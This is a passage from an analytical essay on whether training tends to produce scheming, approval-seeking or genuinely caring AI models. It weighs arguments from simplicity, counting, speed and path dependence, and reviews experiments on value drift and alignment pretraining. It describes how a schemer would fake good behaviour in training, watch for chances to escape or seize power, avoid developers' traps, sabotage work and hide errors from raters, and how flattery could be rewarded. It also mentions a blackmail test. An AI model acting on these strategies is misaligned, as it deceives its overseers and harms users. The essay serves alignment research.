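In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that a schemer is the simplest candidate, though it seems as if it should be the most complicated. A schemer that wants a world full of paperclips has to work out that high ratings would help it get there, so it seems to need everything an approval-seeker needs and a plan as well.

### Christ, Luther and Pascal

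Hubinger assumes that developers keep looking for situations in which the model misbehaves and adding them to the training, until only a model that fully understands what they want can score well. A caring model and a schemer then know the same things and give the same answers.

He explains how they still differ with an analogy from another AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris. In the analogy, God wants people to follow the Bible, and three kinds of people do it well. Jesus Christ follows it because he is God and wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther, the Protestant reformer, wants to obey the Bible and studies it closely to learn what it requires. Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that it is prudent to live as a believer, would rather be doing mathematics but obeys the Bible to the letter because he is afraid of hell.

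| Type of model | Why it does what its developers want | What its goal has to specify | What it works out as it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ | It wants the same thing | The whole of what they want | How to achieve it |
| Luther | It wants to do whatever they want | Where to find out what they want | What they want, and how to achieve it |
| Pascal (the schemer) | It wants something else, and expects good behaviour to pay off | Any long-term goal | That behaving well serves its goal, what they want, and how to achieve it |

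All three tell the family about the rent. The Pascal does so because developers might retrain an assistant that missed it.

Care could take either of the first two forms. A model's goal might contain a full account of what is good for people, like Christ's, or refer to the account already in its world model, like Luther's. The goal of Hubinger's Luther model refers to what the developers want. A goal that referred to what would benefit the user would have the same structure, and a model with that goal would count as caring.

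### Why the schemer's goal stays short

Hubinger pictures a model as having three parts: a world model, an optimisation procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. He doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly, but thinks the conclusions will carry over. The total description length is then

L(model) = L(W) + L(O) + L(G)

where W is the world model, O the optimisation procedure and G the goal. All three types need to understand the world equally well and to be equally good at getting things done, so L(W) and L(O) are about the same for each. Only L(G) can make one type simpler than another.

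The Christ's description has to include everything the developers want. The Luther's has to include the shortest reference that always leads to the right thing. The Pascal's needs only the simplest long-term goal, such as making paperclips, since any long-term goal will do. If the developers ask for something more complicated, the first two descriptions get longer and the Pascal's doesn't. Hubinger therefore concludes that the Pascal, which is the schemer, has the shortest description when the target is complicated enough.

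Suppose, using invented numbers, that a schemer's goal of "gold coins, for ever" takes 30 bits to specify. If the developers only want the model to collect gold coins, an honest model's goal also takes about 30 bits, so the schemer's goal is no simpler. If they want the model to help anyone who asks, and that goal takes 5,000 bits to write out or 200 to refer to reliably, the schemer's goal is 170 bits shorter than the shorter of those two options.

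The conclusion therefore depends on how simple the training target is. Hubinger is less worried about pretraining because predicting text is a very simple aim, and in other work he and his co-authors suggest that it is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. He thinks "maximize human approval" could be much more complex. Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next word should be significantly simpler than getting a high reward. If the two are about equally simple, an approval-seeker's goal is roughly as simple as a schemer's, and Hubinger's comparison is incomplete without the approval-seeker.

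### A plan that nobody has to store

Listeners at Hubinger's talk objected that a schemer must be larger because it has to contain its own goal, a model of the training process and the reasoning that connects them. Hubinger replied that it needs more computation but not a longer description. He based this on the difference between a network's weights, which stay fixed during use, and its activations, the temporary values it calculates for each input.

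A pocket calculator can multiply 4,217 by 389 without having the product, 1,640,413, stored in it, because it stores a method for multiplying. Similarly, a schemer's weights need to hold a goal, a world model and a general ability to plan, but they don't need to hold its reasons for helping in each case. When the family's budget arrives, the schemer can work out that it will get more paperclips if the developers keep it, that they keep assistants that help, and that helping here means mentioning the rent.

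This bears directly on the Cost premise, according to which pretence has "a step that decides what to show" that care lacks. If Hubinger is right, the step takes time whenever the model acts but adds nothing to the model's description length.

Carlsmith thinks the step might add complexity. Unlike a caring model, a schemer has to reason about why a high reward is useful and when to stop playing along. If a network's abilities are less neatly separated than Hubinger's three parts, this reasoning might need extra parameters. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope give a reason to expect less separation. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a planner able to serve any goal is inefficient, because it has to retain information that is useless for its present goal and can't take shortcuts that suit only one kind of task. Training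 a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

That objection was stronger when each network did only one thing. Developers now train assistants to carry out long tasks as varied as writing a program and planning a wedding, and this training develops the flexible planning that Millidge considers complex. An assistant that can pursue a user's aims through many steps probably needs little new machinery to pursue its own. It may still need some extra parameters, for example to recognise a good moment to defect, but nobody has estimated how many.

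### How much a simpler goal saves

Hubinger's Christ is at a great disadvantage in simplicity because its goal spells out the developers' whole target. But a goal could instead refer to the concept of that target, which even a schemer has in its world model. Carlsmith roughly estimates that turning an average concept into a goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than turning the simplest one into a goal. A more complicated target makes the concept longer but doesn't necessarily make it harder to refer to. Hubinger's conclusion depends on Christ's disadvantage growing as the target gets more complicated, and using a reference removes most of that growth, unless so many concepts are similar to the right one that the reference itself has to be long.

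In Carlsmith's view, the best remaining version of the simplicity argument is that more goals are compatible with scheming than with care. A caring AI's goal must be based on concepts close to people's good, while a schemer's can be based on any concept that supports a long-term plan, and some of those may be easier to turn into goals. If each concept had a numbered address, with the developers' target at 12,634 and some suitable schemer's goal among the first 100, the schemer's address would take at most 7 bits and the target's would take 14.

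Whether 7 bits matter depends on how training responds to simplicity. Carlsmith compares the schemer's 7-bit advantage with the size of the network, and 7 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. Hubinger counts bits in absolute terms. If each extra bit halves a policy's probability, 7 bits make the schemer 2^7 (128) times as likely, however large the network is. He describes developers as "some number of bits underwater". If the number is 10, a modest change to training might be enough to make honest models more likely, but if it is 10,000, developers may have to redesign training completely. He doesn't know which number is closer.

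The two ways of counting give vastly different results, and each has some support. In Mingard and colleagues' small networks with a strong simplicity bias, each extra bit roughly halved a function's probability. But if training favours simple policies mainly because they leave more weights free for other uses, as Carlsmith finds most plausible, using 7 fewer parameters will have no noticeable effect. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth for goals in a large pretrained model.

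A strong preference for simple goals also leads to the odd prediction that training could give a model the simplest possible long-term goal even if that goal has nothing to do with the training. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model entirely on collecting gold coins, but it ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen because that happens to be the simplest goal. He is sceptical of this, and most stories about schemers give them goals that grew out of training, such as the curiosity of the drug-designing model in Cotra's example. The prediction is less odd if concepts that were prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, but then care becomes simpler too.

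The same strong preference could remove a schemer's reason to scheme. A schemer behaves well so that training will leave its goal alone. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones anyway, good behaviour doesn't protect the goal, and a model that understood this would gain nothing by pretending. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that the model might think its goal could be the one training favours, and behave accordingly. Carlsmith doesn't see why a model would think so if it could tell that its goal wasn't the simplest.

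### What scheming costs in speed

Hubinger thinks schemers are slower than the other two types. A Christ acts on its goal directly, and a Luther only has to look up what its goal refers to, but a Pascal that wants paperclips has to work out how doing well in training serves that goal before it can start on the budget. He calls this a real source of hope, though not a great one.

Hubinger worries that a preference for speed makes models worse. Developers build larger models to allow more computation. He also points to an experiment in which researchers trained language models of many sizes to translate. The smallest models that could fit the training examples almost perfectly made the most errors on new text, and bigger models did better. A strict preference for speed would select roughly those smallest models. Hubinger infers that the patterns in real data tend to be short to describe rather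 than quick to compute, and he expects developers to move further away from favouring speed as they look for models that generalise well.

That experiment is about a hard limit on size, though. A slight preference for the quicker of two policies needn't do the same damage in a large network with room for both. Hubinger also considers a milder approach, penalising the average computation per input, for instance by rewarding a model for keeping its written reasoning short. He expects this to make deception wasteful on easy inputs but not on hard ones, where the model has to reason at length anyway. That would protect the family with the budget, but perhaps not the patient choosing between two treatments.

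According to Carlsmith, deciding to play along is probably easy for a schemer, but checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power is harder, especially if developers keep staging false opportunities. He compares it to choosing the right day for a coup in a police state where the police control much of what you hear and constantly try to trick you into acting. The schemer may fall into a trap if it checks too little, but too much checking takes attention away from its task and lowers its score.

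Sabotage is the part of scheming that takes the most extra work. A spy in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, could pretend to be loyal by doing exactly what a loyal colleague would do, but a saboteur had to do something different and hide it. A schemer can avoid this extra work by never sabotaging anything, but it may then help its developers build the defences that will stop it later.

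Carlsmith also makes a rough calculation. He supposes that a network can carry out about 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and that a schemer uses 10 of them, or 0.1%, to decide to play along. By his larger estimate, a simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of computation used is therefore at least a thousand times the share of parameters saved, which is why he thinks the extra computation probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

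But no one knows how to weigh a percentage of computation against a percentage of parameters. The network might also lose less by scheming in parallel with its work, or by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Carlsmith notes that the stored conclusion would take up parameters, and that training might then keep the conclusion, which earns the reward, and discard the goal that led to it. He calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as how much room the model has for written reasoning or how early the developers stop training.

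He also mentions another possible disadvantage of a hidden goal, though he gives it little weight. Suppose two equally clever people stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because she loves stacking bricks and the other for a large payment to spend on paperclips. The first will probably stack better, because someone who loves the work picks up many small tastes and habits that help. A caring assistant might similarly develop a sense of where people go wrong with a budget, which a schemer would have to work out from its plan. But many people do excellent work for the money.

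### Counting the schemers

Hubinger also reaches his conclusion by counting the possible models of each type. There is only one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because different copies of the Bible can have the same content, and a vast number of Pascals, because a Pascal can want anything. The more models there are of a given type, the less precise training has to be to produce one.

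Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network that has learned from its examples has to behave in a fairly specific way on new ones, but one that has merely memorised them (overfitting) can do anything. The second kind is therefore far more numerous, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that overfit.

They work this out for an experiment in which a network learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

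19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

Networks generalise to new problems, and wider ones generally do it better, although they can represent more of the wrong answers. Counting possible answers would not predict this. The network trained on 992 addition problems, and a network that gets all of them right could still answer the rest in about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 ways. The share of these that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute, so by this count the network had practically no chance of learning to add.

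Ordinary training can reach a good solution even when many bad ones are nearby. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks got nearly everything right in training but less than 53% right on new cases, where guessing would get 50%. Their weights were often close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% right.

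Belrose and Pope think the underlying mistake is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability if there is no reason to favour any. The answer it gives depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a 50% chance. Bertrand's paradox, which they mention in a note, concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The chance is 1/3 if you pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random.

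### Weighting the count

The parody counts functions and gives each the same weight. Defenders of the counting argument say this is the wrong count, because many settings of a network can produce the same function, and a simple function has more such settings. Steven Byrnes credits Hubinger with this point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, and calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

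A toy example shows how the weighting changes the result. Suppose every program is exactly 100 bits long, and any bits it doesn't need can take any value. If a program that adds needs 40 bits, 60 are left over, so 2^60 programs add correctly. If storing the training answers takes 90 bits, only 10 are left to determine what happens on new problems, so at most 2^10 programs memorise. Programs that add are at least 2^50 times as common, even though there are far more ways to answer new problems wrongly than correctly. This agrees with the experiments on random networks.

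So a weighted count predicts that networks will generalise, and the parody doesn't work against it. Byrnes thinks the same count still favours schemers, because there are far more specifications like "the goal is AARDVARK" and "the goal is ABACUS" than like "the goal is HELPFULNESS". Equivalently, a specification that ends at "the goal is" and leaves the rest to whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that adds "helpfulness", and nearly any goal those bits specify will have nothing to do with people.

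This argument is not affected by Carlsmith's point that goals differ little in length. Even if every goal takes 50 bits, schemers could be vastly more common than caring models, as long as most goals lead to scheming. But the count predicts something only if training picks the goal more or less at random. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has concepts and repeatedly rewards it for helping, so there is no reason to expect the resulting goal to be random.

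Another commenter asks what counting the possible goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. You can infer that your lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that almost all tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. The commenter recalls a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to go right instead of going for the coin, and the experimenters fixed this by moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training games. An astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted those few games, but they would presumably have been more complicated than "get the coin".

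Byrnes answers that the game-playing model was far too weak to scheme. For a model that can scheme, every goal fits the training data, because the best way to serve any goal is to give the right answers for now. Moving the coin can distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", but can't distinguish either from "maximise blackness, and get the coin until nobody is watching". He accepts that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming, and isn't sure that it describes today's best language models well.

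In 2026 the discussion returned to what should determine the weight given to each possible goal. Some critics of counting arguments argue from Bertrand's paradox that the chance of a friendly AI has no meaning until someone specifies how training picks one. Defenders reply that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals on almost any measure not designed to favour them. The critics' best answer is that most strings of DNA that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would presumably give it no legs, yet evolution produces legs reliably because it doesn't draw DNA at random. Developers don't draw models at random either. The analogy leaves open whether their training selects for friendliness as effectively as evolution selects for legs.

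### Whether known biases count against scheming

Belrose and Pope also give positive reasons to think scheming is unlikely. They write that deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, and that scheming seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to fit into a shallow network. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with scheming. They add that the parts of the brain that handle language aren't secretly pursuing an agenda. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

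The point about depth is weaker now that models can reason in writing over many steps, each of which needs only a shallow calculation. The preference for smooth functions is real, but training often overcomes it. For example, a good assistant will change its whole verdict on a budget because of one short note about the rent. A model that has learned to act on such small cues could use the same ability to notice that no one is watching. Both biases may make scheming somewhat less likely, but they are weak evidence for a figure as low as 0.1%.

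They also parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could do something very simple on new inputs, such as always giving the same answer, so by the same reasoning simplicity should favour overfitting. This parody is weaker than the one about counting. The network would still have to store its training answers and a rule for when to stop using them, which makes it complicated overall. A schemer doesn't need to store answers, because it works them out from what it knows about its developers.

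### What remains of the Cost premise

Byrnes has one more argument that bears on Cost. A random network can't deceive anyone, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, couldn't do so effectively, so training has to add the ability to deceive. But people who worry about schemers have very capable models in mind, and these will have the ability whatever their motives. Needing it therefore can't count against the schemer alone. The same is true of the rater model, which a caring assistant also has.

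Being able to scheme doesn't mean a model will, just as most people who could tell a convincing lie to a friend don't. Byrnes's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a capable model to be a schemer. But together with Hubinger's point about run-time reasoning, it seriously weakens the Cost premise as a claim about description length. A capable planner already has nearly everything that scheming requires, and can work out the plan as it goes. Carlsmith is right to suspect that scheming takes some extra parameters, but the number is unlikely to be as large as the optimist was counting on.

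The premise holds as a claim about speed, because a schemer has to do some thinking that a caring model doesn't. It has to do more of this thinking when developers watch closely and set traps. Byrnes agrees that this is evidence against schemers but thinks it might be "infinitesimal". Speed is the only advantage over schemers that Hubinger, Carlsmith and Byrnes all grant to honest models, and developers can increase that advantage somewhat by limiting time and computation.

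Hubinger concludes the opposite, that training will produce schemers by default, but this requires two things he doesn't show. The developers' target has to be hard to refer to even for a model that understands it, and training has to either be sensitive to a difference of a few bits in complexity or leave the goal largely to chance. Carlsmith takes most seriously a looser version of the counting argument, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer. He treats it mainly as a reason not to be confident either way, and it can't support much more than that.

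The argument that care is simpler is weaker against an approval-seeker than against a schemer. Like a schemer, an approval-seeker can exploit every predictable mistake its raters make, but it doesn't have to work out how high ratings would help it make paperclips, or keep watch for a chance to escape. It therefore needs much less of the extra computation that counts against the schemer, and its goal may be nearly as short as the schemer's.

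## Whether care or knowledge of training comes first

Hubinger's comparison of final policies treats training as a choice among finished models. But training builds one model gradually, and it may never reach the policy with the shortest description. Gradient descent takes small steps that improve the current score, so it won't go through a worse score to reach a better policy later. With billions of weights to change, it probably seldom gets completely stuck, but it moves in whichever direction improves the score fastest.

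Once a policy earns full marks, the scores also no longer drive changes in the model. If an assistant learned early to seek approval and did it well, training might leave it seeking approval even if care would take fewer bits to encode.

### High and low path dependence

Path dependence is how much the result of training depends on the order in which the model learns things. Hubinger describes two extremes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, so predicting the result requires knowing which changes came early and how much each one improved the score. With low path dependence, similar runs reach roughly the same simple solution, and only the data and the training method's inductive bias matter.

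Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models did almost equally well on new kinds of examples, while others differed widely. Results are especially inconsistent in reinforcement learning, where the same set-up can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. He also mentions a paper's argument that training results vary so much by chance that researchers could repeat a run until they got a publishable result.

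On the other side, Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' finding that gradient descent and random sampling tend to produce the same functions. He also cites "grokking", in which a network learning arithmetic makes no visible progress on new problems for a long time and then learns exactly the right method. He thinks both possibilities are plausible, with many cases in between.

Grokking is the more encouraging example for the optimist. The network typically memorises its training examples long before it finds the general method, so it replaces a policy that already scores almost perfectly with a simpler one. But a general method for arithmetic is far shorter than a long list of memorised answers. If care is only a few bits shorter than approval-seeking, training would favour it much less strongly.

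### Wheaton's case that understanding comes first

Wheaton's estimate that schemers are less than 1% likely depends on the order of learning. He lists four "foundational properties" that a model needs before it can scheme:

1. Goal-directed behaviour: the model pursues some goal in the outside world.
2. Long-term goals: it cares about what happens after the episode, the stretch of activity that training is currently scoring.
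3. Understanding of the intended goal: it knows what its developers want.
4. Situational awareness: it knows that it is a model in training, and that its behaviour affects how training will change it.

Wheaton argues that scheming is very unlikely if the model understands the intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed, or at least well before it develops any long-term goals. The danger is that a model acquires a long-term goal of its own before it works out what people want, or at about the same time.

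Pretraining should produce the safe order, in which care comes before knowledge of training. It teaches a network what following instructions and behaving ethically involve. It also scores the prediction of each word separately, so it doesn't reward a network for doing worse on one word to do better on a later one. Fine-tuning then only has to get the model to act on a concept it already has. A model that follows a rough substitute, such as "confirm that the columns add up", will score lower on some training examples, and those examples push it towards the real goal.

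A model doesn't need a perfect understanding for this to work. Suppose an assistant wants to help with household budgets but thinks that helping means checking the sums. It has no reason to pretend, because as far as it knows, its goal is the one its developers intended. When it misses a rent increase and loses points, training improves its idea of helping, which also improves its goal because the goal is that idea. A model that wants paperclips has a goal separate from its understanding of what the developers want, so the same correction would only make it better at pretending.

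Wheaton also thinks long-term goals are hard to acquire by accident. Suppose training makes a model that cares only about its present task also care about events a few minutes later. It still has no reason to scheme, because scheming would benefit it only after it escaped its developers' control, perhaps months later. Meanwhile, the extra concern competes with the task and slightly lowers the model's score. Each small step towards a long-term goal has the same effect, until the goal extends far enough ahead to make scheming worthwhile. Developers will eventually want models with long-term goals, but Wheaton expects them to start with shorter tasks, which gives the model time to adopt the right goal.

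One commenter on Wheaton's essay objects that "produce actions that will be rated highly" is also a very simple goal for a model that knows how it is trained. Such a model might adopt high ratings as its goal instead of what the developers intended. Wheaton calls these models "direct reward optimizers" and sets them aside, while acknowledging that they could be dangerous. But they are approval-seekers, which need no long-term goal and benefit from every mistake that raters predictably make. Even if Wheaton is right about schemers, his argument doesn't show that care is more likely than approval-seeking.

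### Hubinger's three paths

Hubinger starts with a model that has learned only proxies, things that usually go along with what its developers want. For example, the game-playing model learned to go right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Developers then add situations in which the proxies fail, and training could take three paths, leading to the models he calls Christ, Luther and Pascal. To judge which path it will take, he asks how many changes each requires and how much each change improves the score.

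Training produces a Christ if it perfects the model's proxies before the model learns about its own training. Pretending would then add nothing to the model's score, so the model stays as it is. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely because refining a goal has diminishing returns. A proxy such as "check the sums and mention anything odd" is good enough for most budgets, and each further refinement corrects fewer cases. Knowledge of the world helps with almost every task, so he expects gradient descent to add a lot of it, including some knowledge of how AI training works. He points out that developers already use far more computation on pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than on fine-tuning, which mostly improves its proxies.

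The model's understanding of what its developers want therefore becomes more accurate than its proxies. It might know that a family would want to hear about the rent without using that knowledge in its answers. Starting to use it improves the model's score immediately, and this can happen in two ways.

A Luther replaces its proxies with a pointer to its own understanding of what its developers want. This can happen gradually, as a new circuit grows beside the old proxies and takes over. But the pointer has to pick out the right thing in every case, which is difficult. It might instead pick out whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother, but not if people raised it. Each such error lowers the model's score, and correcting them all takes many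 training steps.

On the path to a Pascal, training keeps the model's proxy goals but makes them long-term. A model whose goal was to get gold coins in the current episode now aims to get them forever, so it does what its developers want for now, immediately using everything it knows about their wishes. Hubinger considers this a short and simple change, after which the model's scores create no pressure to correct its goal. If developers catch such a model misbehaving and retrain it, he expects it to become more cautious about when to defect, since that is a smaller change than becoming honest.

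Hubinger's conclusion depends on that extension being a single easy step. Wheaton has the stronger argument for models trained on short tasks, since a goal that reaches only slightly further ahead brings no extra reward. Hubinger has since put the chance that pretraining, with at most light fine-tuning, will produce a coherent schemer at about 5%. He worries about heavier reinforcement learning. When developers train a model on tasks that take days, they reward it for planning well ahead, so its goals could come to reach further into the future even if scheming didn't increase its reward at every stage. But wanting to finish a week's programming is still very different from wanting something that will matter after training ends.

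### Whether clumsy manipulation blocks the way

A reply to Cotra's 2022 essay makes a similar argument about manipulation. Skills usually grow fairly smoothly in training, so a model that can fool careful raters will earlier have been able to fool only careless ones. Developers could penalize this early, clumsy manipulation by setting traps, or by having more careful raters check some answers at random. If the clumsy manipulator then scores worse than a model that doesn't try to manipulate anyone, gradient descent won't move towards clumsy manipulation, and so won't reach the skilled manipulation that would develop from it.

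In the earlier example with mixed raters, hiding the rent increase raised the expected reward only if fewer than one rater in six would notice. A clumsy manipulator gets caught more often than that, so training discourages it from hiding things. If careful raters check a random fifth of all answers and always spot the omission, hiding the increase never raises the expected reward.

The argument's proponent admits that almost nobody was making this kind of effort at the time. Another commenter points out that smooth growth can still be very fast, especially in models with memory, which can learn a lot between weight updates.

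The best answer is that a model can become good at manipulation without practising it. Raters rightly reward it for explaining a difficult scientific subject or tactfully correcting someone's mistake, and both tasks teach it how people think and what persuades them. A model that wanted high ratings might consider hiding the rent increase, judge that it would probably get caught, and report it instead. Once its other skills had improved enough to bring its chance of getting caught below one in six, it would try deception for the first time and would probably succeed. Until then, raters would have seen only good behaviour.

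This answer assumes that the model already wants high ratings. It explains how an approval-seeker could become dangerous, but not how training would produce one. Producing one may not require any manipulation. A hurried rater prefers a slightly warmer answer, and then one that is warmer still, so training rewards every small step towards flattery. Careful spot checks could stop some of this, but the model never has to pass through a stage where clumsiness would lower its ratings.

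### Assistants that have already read about their training

In 2022, Hubinger thought language models already knew many facts about AI training, because they had to predict the text of research papers, but didn't understand that they were being trained themselves. Assistants from 2025 and 2026 start with much more knowledge. Their pretraining text covers human kindness, how people rate chatbots, how companies train them, and what a scheming AI might do. Some models also recognise when developers are training them, according to work cited in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Assistants therefore know about both training and what helps people before they receive their first rating.

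This rules out Hubinger's path to a Christ, because a model that knew about training all along can't perfect its proxies before learning about it. It also removes a premise his pessimism depends on, that a model begins with crude proxies and only later learns what its developers want. A pretrained model already has a concept of helping people when fine-tuning begins, and developers can refer to it in plain English. The pointer no longer has to start from something like "whatever Bob says", although it could still settle on what looks helpful instead of what helps.

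Wheaton can no longer assume that models lack situational awareness when fine-tuning begins. The main remaining obstacle to scheming is their lack of long-term goals, and developers are weakening that obstacle by training models on longer tasks. But his argument depends most on models gaining understanding before long-term goals, and that order holds even more clearly now than when he described it.

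The argument from small steps is weakened more, because it depends on training starting with a model that can't manipulate anyone. A pretrained model can already write a persuasive letter or a convincing excuse, so it may be past the stage when its manipulation is clumsiest before any rater sees an answer.

Pretraining supplies the knowledge that both care and approval-seeking need, so which comes first depends on which knowledge the model first connects to its choices. Care may have a modest head start because developers usually begin fine-tuning with examples of good answers, most of which actually help the user. An assistant can learn from these before it has any chance to benefit from a rater's mistakes. This head start is useful only if later training preserves it.

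### How much later training preserves

Several recent experiments have tested whether the effects of early training last. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions that language models expressed on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training the models to imitate example answers changed these opinions quickly. In one model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of this training stage. Later training on people's preferences between pairs of answers changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard data sets mostly expressed the same values. When the researchers made a data set in which the paired answers expressed clearly different values, preference training could change the model's opinions.

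The same may be true of motives. If care and approval-seeking usually earn the same ratings, whichever develops first could persist simply because training rarely favors the other.

How long an early lesson lasts also depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of a model to imitate eleven different mixtures of typical Republican and Democratic survey answers. A second round of imitation with a roughly balanced mixture removed the resulting lean, however strong it was. Preference training with a balanced mixture left the models close to where they started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to become balanced. When the training included reinforcement learning, no mixture could restore balance in some of the models. Path dependence was therefore much higher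 for the methods that developers use later in fine-tuning than for imitation.

Two models can also behave alike and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a small, partly trained language model and trained each on a different final batch of pretraining text, about 1% as much as the model had already been trained on. One copy's batch was ordinary web pages, and another's was harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After identical training on example conversations, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained both on preferences for helpful answers, and the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the web copy and 24 in the other. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task reduced the rate by 17 points in the web copy and 6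 in the other.

Lu and colleagues also trained two copies on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the copy trained on the safety text last lost 25 points, while the copy trained on it first lost 44. This is unusually direct evidence that the order of training matters, but the lasting effect was a habit of refusing, not care. The copy trained on the safety text last also refused more harmless requests. Its advantage almost disappeared when the final batch was only about 0.01% the size of the earlier training text, so developers of large models would need a great deal of safety text.

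Training can weaken a behaviour without erasing it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that lose some of their safe behaviour in later fine-tuning but regain it much faster than they first learned it. If motives work the same way, an assistant that had drifted from care towards seeking approval might be fairly easy to bring back, but a habit of flattery that developers thought they had removed could also return quickly.

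Developers can try to put good values in place before fine-tuning begins. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and asked them how an AI assistant would act in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. The ordinary model chose the harmful option 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about AIs that behaved well, about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. On scenarios that none of the documents covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After both models had the same fine-tuning and were given a prompt asking for good behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on the documents. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout.

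These results suggest that what a model expects of AI assistants before fine-tuning still affects its behaviour afterwards. Tice and colleagues hope that a good starting point will make a model less likely to pick up an unwanted goal early in fine-tuning and then protect it, but they haven't tested this. An approval-seeker could also choose the acceptable option in their scenarios. Behaviour after fine-tuning doesn't always match the earlier training either, since models trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better after fine-tuning than the ordinary model did.

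Anthropic has tried something similar on larger models. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, before the usual fine-tuning. With a large set of these documents and stories, the rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate test on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

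The reinforcement learning pushed the model in the same direction as the documents did, so it was a mild test of whether good values last. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

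## Dispositions that are neither care nor pretence

An assistant can tell a family about a rent increase without either caring about them or putting on an act for a rater. The Coverage premise is that no such third disposition scores as well as care and pretence while being simpler than both. If one exists, a preference for simplicity would lead training to it, even if the optimists are right that pretence is more complex than care.

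### Four other ways to look caring

An assistant might have many learned habits, each triggered by some feature of a request, with no overall aim connecting them. For example, a note beside a column of figures would lead it to compare the two, and a worried tone would lead it to soften its answer.

The assistant might instead play a caring character that it learned from text, such as a conscientious bookkeeper, and answer as that character would. It might also defer to its instructions, choosing answers by whether they do what the instructions require. Finally, it might aim at something that usually accompanies people's good and is easier to detect, such as the user's expressed satisfaction, since people tend to say thank you when someone has helped them.

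None of these dispositions requires the AI to predict a rater's response or hide an aim, so they don't involve the extra work of pretence. Some could still be called feigned care, because the behaviour looks caring but happens for another reason.

Suppose there are three versions of the family budget case. In two, the user would be glad to hear about the missing $3,000, and these versions differ only in whether the rater would notice the error. In the third, the user has just lost a job and would be upset to hear about the error.

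| Disposition | The rater would notice | The rater would not notice | The user would be upset to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Reports the error | Reports the error | Reports it, perhaps gently |
| Learned habits | Reports it if it has a habit of comparing notes with figures | The same | Depends on whether the habit of flagging errors or of soothing people is stronger |
| Caring character | Reports the error | Reports the error | Reports it if the character is one who gives bad news |
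| Deference | Reports it if "check my budget" covers it | The same | The same, unless the user has asked not to hear bad news |
| Attachment to expressed satisfaction | Reports it, because the user will be grateful | The same | Leaves it out or plays it down |

Developers who want to catch an approval-seeker can compare what it does when a rater would and wouldn't notice a mistake. That comparison doesn't expose any of these four dispositions, because none of them depends on who is rating. (The habit of comparing notes with figures would develop only if some earlier raters had rewarded it.)

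In the case of the upset user, an assistant that wants the user to express satisfaction acts differently from one that cares about the user, provided that the first counts only what the user says during the conversation. If it also counted what the user would say in December, it would report the error, as a caring assistant would. Substitutes for care can therefore resemble it more or less closely.

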